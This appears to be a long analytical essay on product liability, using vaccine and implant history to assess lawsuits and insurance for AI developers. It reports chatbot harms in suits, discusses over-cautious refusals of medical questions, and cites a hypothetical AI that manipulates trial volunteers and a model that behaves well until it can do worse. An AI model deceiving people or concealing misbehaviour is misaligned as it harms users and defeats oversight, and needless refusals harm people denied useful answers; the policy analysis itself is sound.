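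*Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) reports that the wholesale price of DTP vaccine rose by more than 6,000% between 1970 and 1987. Consumer prices roughly tripled over the same period. Wyeth stopped making its whooping cough vaccine in June 1984, and Connaught announced six months later that it would too. That December the Centers for Disease Control asked doctors to postpone booster shots for older children so that there would be enough vaccine for babies. By 1986 the number of DTP manufacturers had fallen from eight to two, and the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine each had only one manufacturer.

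It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. Some plaintiffs' lawyers accused the manufacturers of cutting production to frighten Congress into protecting them, and Engstrom thinks this is hard to rule out. Connaught resumed sales within months. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) also points to rising production costs and a market much smaller than the one for ordinary drugs. *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (National Academies, 1985) reported that few people had tried to measure the effect of liability.

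Later price changes are better evidence. Lederle charged $11.40 a dose for DTP in 1986. After Congress set up the fund, Lederle cut its list price in four steps to $5.41 and attributed the cuts to the fall in lawsuits, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter. If the company was right, about half of the 1986 price had gone towards liability.

### How the compensation fund works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires families to bring their claims first to a federal programme, which began work in October 1988. A family files a petition against the government, not the manufacturer. One of eight officials called special masters, who handle only vaccine cases, then decides whether the vaccine caused the injury and how much to pay. The family does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

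A published table makes causation easier to prove. It lists the injuries that experts accept that each vaccine can cause, and how soon each should appear. If a child has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a DTP shot, for example, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For an injury not in the table, the family has to prove causation in the usual way.

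The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 for a death. It pays the family's lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as the claim was made in good faith and had a reasonable basis. A family that rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but on few grounds. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

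A tax on each dose pays for this. Between 1988 and 1992 the tax was $4.56 for DTP but six cents for a children's vaccine without the whooping cough component. Buyers therefore paid more for the vaccine that produced more claims, much as they would under strict liability. But every manufacturer of DTP paid the same rate, so making a safer version did not lower a company's tax. Since 1997 the tax has been a flat 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

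Congress wanted quick decisions, and the law now sets a deadline of 240 days. But Engstrom found that many cases took years, longer than ordinary lawsuits that went to judgment, and that working out the payment often added another year or two. Families with similar injuries also got different results. Much of the difficulty lay in deciding whether a vaccine had caused an injury not in the table, which was no easier without the need to prove fault.

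The Act did more for supply. Kim and colleagues studied 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995 and compared the four that the Act covered with types that it did not. Production of the covered vaccines rose after the Act, but production of certain other vaccines rose three to six times as much when Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began paying for them. Four vaccines are a small sample, and part of the increase in the covered vaccines probably came from a second dose of measles vaccine, which doctors began giving in 1989.

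*Vaccines and Product Liability* (Regulation, 1985) warned that liability threatened promising new vaccines as well as existing ones. Kim and colleagues found that companies ran more clinical trials when Medicare promised to pay for a vaccine, but that protection from lawsuits had little effect. A shortage of paying customers seems to have held back new vaccines more than liability did.

Vaccine safety did not obviously suffer after Congress removed most of the threat of lawsuits. The Act also required the government to monitor bad reactions and promote better vaccines, and in the 1990s American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects. The earlier lawsuits may have encouraged companies to develop that vaccine, but doctors switched to it after the Act passed.

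### Why vaccines are a hard case for strict liability

Childhood immunisation saves about $10 for every dollar spent, according to The American Prospect (1991), but manufacturers' returns are limited and uncertain. A vaccinated child also protects other children, whose parents pay the manufacturer nothing for that protection. Since so much of the benefit goes to others, a manufacturer that has to pay for every injury may stop making a vaccine that society badly needs.

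But children injured by vaccines have an unusually strong claim to compensation. States require vaccination for school partly to protect other people, so these children took a risk partly for others' benefit. The vaccine injury fund lets vaccines stay on the market and still pays injured children without proof of fault.

The DTP vaccine episode is weaker evidence against strict liability than it first appears. Buyers kept paying for DTP after enormous price rises, so the market could bear a high cost for injuries, but it worked badly when nobody could predict that cost. Congress replaced the uncertainty with a known tax and kept liability without fault. Before 1986, the courts had not imposed liability for every injury. Reyes won because of a missing warning, and many other families lost because they could not prove a defect, causation or which company had made the dose. Manufacturers still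 had to pay lawyers to defeat those claims.

### Liability costs and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared what each large American manufacturer in its 1980s sample spent on liability insurance with the company's research and development spending as a share of sales.

At low to moderate liability costs, companies that paid more for liability also did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the effect was negative. Viscusi and Moore estimated that, for a company with average liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims about defective designs.

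The comparison does not prove that liability caused the research. A company that invents unfamiliar products may spend heavily on research and also pay more for insurance because insurers can't judge the risk. But an earlier study by the economists Galasso and Luo, which followed changes in the law, found a similar link between liability and innovation. When states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, inventors there filed fewer patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

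### How lawsuits over jaw implants reached DuPont

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found a case in which liability greatly damaged innovation. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break apart and damage patients' bones. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied one of the materials.

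Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont earned a total of a few thousand dollars from them. Patients and their spouses brought 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial and avoided paying damages because of the rule that protects makers of sound component parts, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In one industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers. Implants brought in a tiny fraction of their revenue, so they had little to lose by refusing. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers suddenly had trouble finding materials, although the lawsuits that scared off the suppliers were about jaw and breast implants.

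Galasso and Luo sorted 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, then compared categories made up mostly of implants with the rest, before and after 1990. According to a 2019 draft of their paper, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new high-risk implants also fell.

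Lost supplies were most likely the main cause of the drop in implant patents, rather than patients' fear of implants or implant makers' own fear of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced the same patients and courts when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials abroad. American companies' implant patents fell considerably more than foreign companies' did. The number of implant operations also showed no clear drop.

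Most of the suppliers' customers were in other industries, so their number of patents for the affected plastics did not fall, even at DuPont.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from implant suits if their material was sound and they had no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Four or five years later, American implant patents returned to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices. Manufacturers had also found other suppliers by then, so the law may not be the only reason for the recovery. Patents never rose above the old level to make up for the decline, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo put the loss at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this figure is rough and doesn't fully subtract the harm the missing devices might have done.

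### Good products lost, or safer ones gained?

The number of implant patents fell at every level of quality, measured by how often later patents cited them, and fell least at the middle levels. If liability had removed only dangerous products, the lost patents should have been mostly poor or risky ones. The vaccine shortage also had little to do with which company's vaccine was safest. In both cases, companies abandoned a whole line of business because they could not separate the safe sales from the risky ones.

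Lawsuits against the companies that design products have had a different effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. In the 2024 working paper, a company facing a mass lawsuit was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of the disputed type. Such lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. The number of new products recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, other types of device were unaffected, and the companies kept filing patents as before. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than their earlier ones.

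Even here, patients waited years for new devices. One reason may be that a company's lawyers worry about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because plaintiffs may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. The study also covers few disputes, since only 28 of about 2,000 device types were ever involved in one.

The different results probably depend on what the company can control and what it would lose by leaving the market. A maker of hip implants can improve the design and has a business to protect. DuPont could do almost nothing to make a jaw implant safer, and it lost very little by refusing to supply one. None of these studies compares strict liability with negligence, and most of the evidence comes from health care, where regulation affects the result. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that if the FDA already demands more safety than liability would, lawsuits raise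 prices without making products safer. Most AI models face no such regulator, so liability could do more to make them safer.

### Medical advice

The developer of a general chatbot controls the product's design, as a hip implant maker does, but may be able to drop medical advice as easily as DuPont stopped supplying materials for implants. If liability mainly removes useful products, the developer will train the model to refuse medical questions, including those it answers well. If liability mainly encourages safer design, the developer will instead train the model to ask about a patient's age, weight and other medicines before suggesting a dose, and to refuse only when it can't answer safely.

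Whether a developer makes a feature more accurate or stops offering it probably depends partly on how much the feature earns. A company that sells only a medical assistant has to make it accurate or go out of business. A general developer could have its model refuse health questions and keep most of its subscribers, unless those questions are a large part of why they pay.

Refusing also carries less legal risk than answering. Someone who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may sue, but someone who gets no answer and ignores the symptoms of a heart attack will rarely have a claim. Similarly, a child who caught whooping cough during a vaccine shortage could hardly have sued Wyeth for leaving the market. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by tracking both refusals and wrong answers. The public is losing useful answers if refusals rise on questions that models already answer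 reliably, whereas liability is making the feature safer if wrong answers fall while refusals stay about the same.

### Small companies and open weights

A small company that builds a health service on another company's model is in much the same position as the heart valve makers. The model's developer may earn little from that company and know little about its patients. Galasso and Luo say their findings could apply to AI because start-ups are important in the field and the harms are hard to predict.

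Many of the suppliers that kept selling to implant makers demanded a promise to cover any legal costs and proof that the buyer had enough insurance. An AI developer could ask the same of the companies that deploy its models. A large hospital company could agree, but a start-up might not be able to. Implant patents did fall least among the six largest patent holders. The developer's own research might continue without slowing, as DuPont's did. Judging the effect of liability by the progress of frontier models could therefore miss the loss of services built on them.

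The comparison with DuPont does not hold when the model is most of the product, because the developer then has far more control over safety than DuPont had. Making that developer liable is therefore more likely to lead to a better model. The 1998 law made a similar distinction by protecting only suppliers that took no part in designing the implant.

A developer that publishes open weights can't turn away only the risky users or charge them more. If a court held it liable for what those users did, it could reduce the risk only by making the model safer before release or by not releasing it. It could, for example, leave material about dangerous viruses out of the training data, which would be harder for users to undo than a trained refusal. But a developer that gives its model away has no sales of the model to pay for that work. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open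 models, such as helping scientists and spreading the technology, probably outweighed the risks they added. Most of those benefits go to people other than the developer, so a liable developer would have little reason to consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

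## Have lawsuits already changed what AI companies do?

Character.AI and OpenAI added protections for young or distressed users after families sued them. The timing suggests the lawsuits mattered, but OpenAI had begun some of the work before its first suit over a suicide, and regulators, legislators and journalists were also putting pressure on both companies. The plaintiffs generally claim negligence as well as strict product liability, so we can't tell from these changes which rule has more effect.

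### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over her son's death. The same day, the company introduced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company had probably prepared the changes earlier, perhaps because it expected a suit.

The company went much further a year later, five months after Judge Conway let Garcia's claims proceed. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November. Until then it would limit teenagers' chats to two hours a day, and then lower that limit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was also introducing a new age-checking system, and planned to let teenagers make videos and stories with the characters instead.

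Character.AI called the ban "the right thing to do given the questions that have been raised" about teenagers and chatbots, The American Bazaar reported. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the ban to both lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. California enacted a law on companion chatbots that month, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement.

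In Shavell's terms, Character.AI first took more care and then cut its activity level. The ban suggests that the threat of liability can lead a company to give up part of its business, even when the plaintiff also claims negligence. Character.AI settled with Garcia in January 2026 and announced bankruptcy that October.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their product liability claim rests on the safety an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the parents' lawyers promised to prove OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market to make billions.

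On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its training was supposed to prevent. OpenAI promised parental controls and easier access to emergency services. It had planned to write about this after its next major update, but said that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so sooner.

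A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised the parental controls within a month. Parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI also planned to send conversations showing such distress to models that reason longer before answering. It said this work was already under way. OpenAI released the parental controls that September.

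In its formal answer in November, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It cited its terms of use, which prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of information, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times.

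The misuse defence looks weak because OpenAI plainly foresaw such conversations. It said in August that it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to offer support. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they show that the safeguard often worked, but they also suggest that ChatGPT kept responding despite many signs of danger.

OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI later reported in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family wanted only some of them kept sealed. The case is now one of the coordinated suits in San Francisco.

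### The later suits

In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more suits claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions, including some with no history of mental illness (Fortune, 2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion to consolidate the cases. Five of the eight cases discussed in the motion involved the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

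Plaintiffs have since sued over other kinds of harm. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay seeking care, and that the delay ended in a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

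Reese Gourley, a survivor of the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has also sued OpenAI, and the parties are arguing over whether the First Amendment protects the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

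Florida's own suit, filed in June 2026, seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and penalties could reach billions of dollars, according to Stan. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). A ruling for Florida would affect OpenAI's models before release, a stage that product liability does not cover.

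The eight states that sued in October 2026 mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. If that accusation is true, the Raine suit had not ended the practice it challenged.

### Models, access and warnings

The companies changed how their models respond, who may use them and, to a lesser extent, what they tell users.

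| Change | Kind | Company's stated reason | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's break reminders, August 2025 | Warning | Helping users control their time | Press reports of users' delusions |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | Access | Teenagers' particular needs | Raine suit, federal inquiry into chatbots and children |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-5, October 2025 | Model | Recognising distress more reliably | The same, and California's new law |
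| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Access | Doubts about how teenagers should use chatbots | Several suits, proposed federal ban |
| OpenAI's age prediction, January 2026 | Access | Protecting teenagers while giving adults more freedom | Seven more suits, plans for adult content |
| OpenAI's safety summaries, May 2026 | Model | Noticing danger that emerges over time | Suits over violence as well as suicide |
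| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Model and access | Supporting learning with stronger protections | Florida's suit |

Changes to the model can protect users of any age. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules in 91% of tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Mental health professionals who compared replies also found that it gave 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. OpenAI chose the tests and the rules, and the professionals agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The results show that the model changed, but not how many deaths or injuries the change prevented.

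The safety summaries are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in test cases about suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases about harm to others.

Restrictions on minors would have helped few of the people in the first suits. Only two of the eight cases in the coordination motion involved minors, and three of the five people who died were adults. ChatGPT for Teens has stricter rules, for example against romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. But it applies only to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system judges to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

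Warnings and contracts seem to have changed least. OpenAI added break reminders and repeatedly tells teenage users that the chatbot is AI. The terms of use serve mostly as a legal defence, as in the Raine case. A company that relied on them instead of improving its model would reduce its legal risk without making anyone safer.

### Was liability the cause?

Internal documents would be the best evidence that lawsuits changed what companies do. An email showing that managers introduced a safeguard earlier because of a lawsuit would be far more persuasive than the lawsuit and the safeguard coming close together in time. So would an insurer's demand for a safeguard, or a settlement that required one. Researchers could also compare companies that families had sued with similar companies that had not been sued, or compare a chatbot's disputed features with its other features. Comparing countries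 would help less, because the companies often make the same change everywhere. For example, Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists Character.AI's ban in its guide to the app.

OpenAI's earlier statements suggest that the Raine suit was not the only cause of the changes. On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the suit, OpenAI announced the break reminders in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusions or emotional dependency. It was already working with more than 90 doctors on such conversations. It also said that GPT-5, launched that month, gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

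The October improvements don't closely match the Raine complaint either. Adam's parents were suing over a suicide, but the largest gain was in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, where the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had worked on suicide for longer, though, so there was more room for improvement on psychosis.

Other changes match the complaints in the suit better. Within a week of the suit, OpenAI set a date for parental controls. It had admitted that safeguards could fail in long conversations, and it then worked on that problem. In October it also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. That partly answers the complaint about testing, although it doesn't guarantee more time for the tests.

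OpenAI says that it improves its technology "independent of any litigation". This is weak evidence that the suit had no effect, because a defendant that credited a lawsuit with a new safeguard would be asked why it hadn't added the safeguard sooner. The suit probably sped up work that OpenAI had already begun and made it give more attention to teenagers. But the publicity about Adam's death might have had much the same effect without a claim for damages, and the Federal Trade Commission began asking OpenAI, Character.AI and other companies about children's safety weeks after the suit.

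The evidence that liability caused the change is somewhat stronger for Character.AI. The company faced several suits and had already lost its main arguments for dismissing one of them when it gave up a service that teenagers wanted. But the proposed federal ban might have forced it to give up the service anyway.

### Less disclosure and over-cautious answers

OpenAI has published more about its users' distress since the Raine suit. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users it reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) would have such conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing the results of safety tests designed for under-18s.

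The newer suits give OpenAI reasons to publish less. The eight states quote its admissions about the Hugging Face break-in and cite its unfulfilled promise to spend more computing power on safety research. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A company that expects such claims can protect itself by promising and admitting less, without making its models any safer.

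A company may also delay repairs during a lawsuit because plaintiffs could use the repairs as evidence against it. Some makers of medical devices may have done this. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence. California excludes it in negligence cases, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that plaintiffs may use it under strict liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and invite more claims. OpenAI has acted as the court expected mass producers to, and kept updating ChatGPT while families sued it. A chatbot update, unlike a new medical device, needs no regulator's approval, and delay would leave hundreds of millions of users with the old version.

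There is little evidence on whether ChatGPT has become too cautious. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the safety summaries. But the test covered only one feature in ordinary conversations, where warning signs would rarely appear, so it doesn't show how often false alarms cut off conversations with novelists or grieving users.

Age prediction has a clearer drawback. When OpenAI's system can't estimate someone's age with confidence, it applies the stricter settings, and an adult has to send a selfie to an identity-checking service to remove them. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) gives no figure for how often this happens.

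Character.AI's ban ended harmless conversations along with dangerous ones, much as DuPont stopped supplying materials for safe implants as well as faulty ones. The suits over medical advice could lead OpenAI to restrict answers to health questions in a similar way, but it is too early to know whether they will.

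## What happens when the damage exceeds what a developer can pay?

The victims go without most of their compensation, and the developer has too little reason to prevent the harm. A company can't lose more than it has, so damages beyond that don't affect its decisions. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell's basic model leaves the problem out by assuming that everyone can pay.

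In Ramakrishnan's example, a model might cause $200 billion of harm, and its developer has $5 billion in assets. The risk of catastrophe is 2% without a safety programme. The developer can choose one of three programmes, and under strict liability it would compare the totals in this table.

| Safety programme | Remaining risk | Developer's expected damages | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
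|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The developer picks the $10 million programme because the $200 million one would save it only $45 million in expected damages, even though it would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm. If the catastrophe then happened, the victims would receive at most 2.5 cents for each dollar lost.

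A richer developer takes more care because it has more to lose. It would choose the $50 million programme if its assets were between $8 billion and $37.5 billion, and the $200 million programme if they were above $37.5 billion. Moving from the $50 million programme to the $200 million one costs an extra $150 million and cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss of a developer with $37.5 billion in assets by $150 million.

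### What the valuations of late 2026 change

The leading developers are now far above that threshold. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A company worth that much could lose the whole $200 billion, so strict liability would lead it to choose the best programme.

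A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company whose model had just shut down a power grid. The company might then be unable to raise $200 billion for the victims. The threat of liability would still give the company a reason to be careful beforehand, because its shareholders would know how much they stood to lose.

Some harms would exceed even these valuations. Weil considers a catastrophe that kills a million people. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put the loss above $10 trillion.

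A rich developer can also keep its wealth out of victims' reach. It could run a risky service through a subsidiary with few assets, since courts rarely make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts. Or it could leave the service to a small deployer, much as Allied Chemical did with its pesticide. A wealthy foreign developer may have no assets in the country where the victims live. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments.

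### Would negligence do better?

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence often gives a company close to insolvency better incentives than strict liability does, because a developer that can show it was careful owes nothing. He imagines two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with the first and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. A developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find the developer not liable because it chose the safer release. If the developer had $900 billion, each ten-point increase in its chance of winning such a case would be worth $900 million on average, given the 1% risk of disaster.

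He adds that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell the executives that better testing might save the company from ruin. The lawyer can't promise that under strict liability, so decisions may pass to business managers and programmers who worry less about such risks.

His $200 billion example supports negligence less than he suggests. Even if courts reliably required the $200 million programme, a developer with $5 billion would choose the $10 million one and risk bankruptcy. The larger programme would free it from liability, but the smaller one would cost it only $60 million on average, including damages. A developer would still need $30 billion in assets before the best programme became worthwhile under negligence, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

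A negligence rule would help if courts accepted the $50 million programme as reasonable care. The developer would then choose that programme, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is better than an expected cost of $60 million. Even if it weren't sure of winning, it would choose the $50 million programme as long as juries accepted it more than 60% of the time and always found the $10 million one negligent.

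All this depends on how well courts judge care, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive is only as strong as the developer's confidence that courts will recognise reductions in risk. If jurors would find any developer negligent after a catastrophe, negligence works just like strict liability. If they would accept the $10 million programme as sufficient care because every competitor had one like it, the developer would buy that programme and the victims wouldn't get even the $5 billion. It would be hard for jurors to tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.1% risk for a kind of disaster that had never happened before.

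### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter harms this large. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that the law should focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil replied that after a catastrophe the company may be bankrupt or the courts may have stopped working, and that nobody could sue over human extinction. He would make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

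In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Weil would have the court award them compensation, plus punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that the same tendency to deceive might have caused.

The size of each punitive award depends on how many smaller accidents come before a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If 1,000 lawsuits over smaller accidents came first, $5 billion of punitive damages in each would make developers bear the full cost. If only ten came first, each award would have to be $500 billion, which few developers could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal probably fails in the second case, and says that if smaller accidents turn out to be that rare, the government may need to approve models before release, as it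 does new drugs. He adds that a model that understood its situation might behave well until it could do something far worse, in which case no smaller accidents would come first.

Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil wants technical researchers to develop methods for this, but even if they succeeded, current law would restrict punitive damages. These generally require outrageous conduct, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the compensatory award. Volunteers with $10 million of injuries could therefore seldom win $100 million, let alone $5 billion.

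The proposal also works only if someone sues. The break-in at Hugging Face was roughly the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but the company doesn't plan to sue. A developer facing a $5 billion award could also save billions by offering an injured person many times her losses to settle quietly.

### Compulsory insurance

If the law required the developer in Ramakrishnan's example to insure against the full $200 billion, an insurer that knew which programme the developer had would base the premium on it. Before overheads, the premium would be $2 billion with the $10 million programme, $1 billion with the $50 million one and $200 million with the best one. The developer's total cost would then match society's, so it would choose the best programme. But if the insurer couldn't tell the programmes apart, it would charge the same for all of them, and the developer would buy the cheapest.

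In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that insurers would have to study how an AI disaster could happen and inspect developers, because they would have no record of past disasters to base prices on. Competing insurers tend to neglect safety research because their rivals benefit from it too. But AI catastrophes would be so expensive that insurers would have to pool their money, which would remove most of the competition.

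Trout also thinks insurance would correct a bias in favor of the developers that most underestimate the danger. They are likely to move fastest and win the market, but a premium would make them pay now for a risk they would otherwise dismiss.

Trout would apply the scheme to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care. He wanted the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves. That was reasonable in 2024, but a $200 billion cap would now protect a company worth $1.75 trillion from losses it could bear.

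Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He adds that regulators would need to estimate the most harm each system was likely to cause before deciding how much insurance to require, and that model testing isn't yet good enough for this.

### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

Trout's model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and in 2024 extended to the end of 2065. It provides money for the victims of a nuclear accident in three stages:

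1. The operator of each large nuclear power plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance, which it buys from a pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute, whoever had the accident. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus up to 5% for legal costs, and pays no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion.
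3. At a total of about $16 billion, the industry's liability ends. Congress has promised to consider what further compensation to provide, but it doesn't have to pay any particular amount.

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares a nuclear accident "extraordinary", operators give up most of their defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The commission has never done so, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The operator's insurance also covers its suppliers, so victims don't need to work out which company was to blame.

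The scheme makes some money available quickly, but $16 billion might not be enough. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima accident has come to several times that. The scheme also gives each operator a fairly small financial stake in the victims' losses. For a plant with one reactor, the operator's insurance and its own contribution come to less than $700 million, and other reactor operators pay nearly all the rest.

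Other pressures probably do more to keep reactors safe. An operator can lose its plant or its licence, and federal inspectors visit regularly. Because every company loses money and public trust after an accident anywhere, the companies also watch each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes how the institute once got two top executives at a utility removed by showing the utility's board and the regulator the warnings that the utility had ignored.

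A pooled fund for AI would have far fewer members than the nuclear one, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. To raise $200 billion, ten companies would each have to promise $20 billion, and the careful ones would object to paying for harm caused by a reckless rival. They might watch that rival closely, but they would also have a reason to keep new competitors out. Weil has a different objection to the nuclear comparison, which is that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a frontier model safe.

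### What insurers cover now

Insurers have started to sell cover for ordinary AI mistakes while excluding AI from some of their general policies. Munich Re has insured companies against poorly performing models since 2018. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover a business's legal costs and damages if its chatbot did much worse than it had in an initial assessment. Policies like these suit a deployer whose chatbot might offer customers a discount that doesn't exist, because the insurer can test the chatbot and estimate how often it goes wrong.

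General liability policies are becoming less dependable for harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. A business therefore has to read its policy to find out whether it covers injuries caused by a chatbot.

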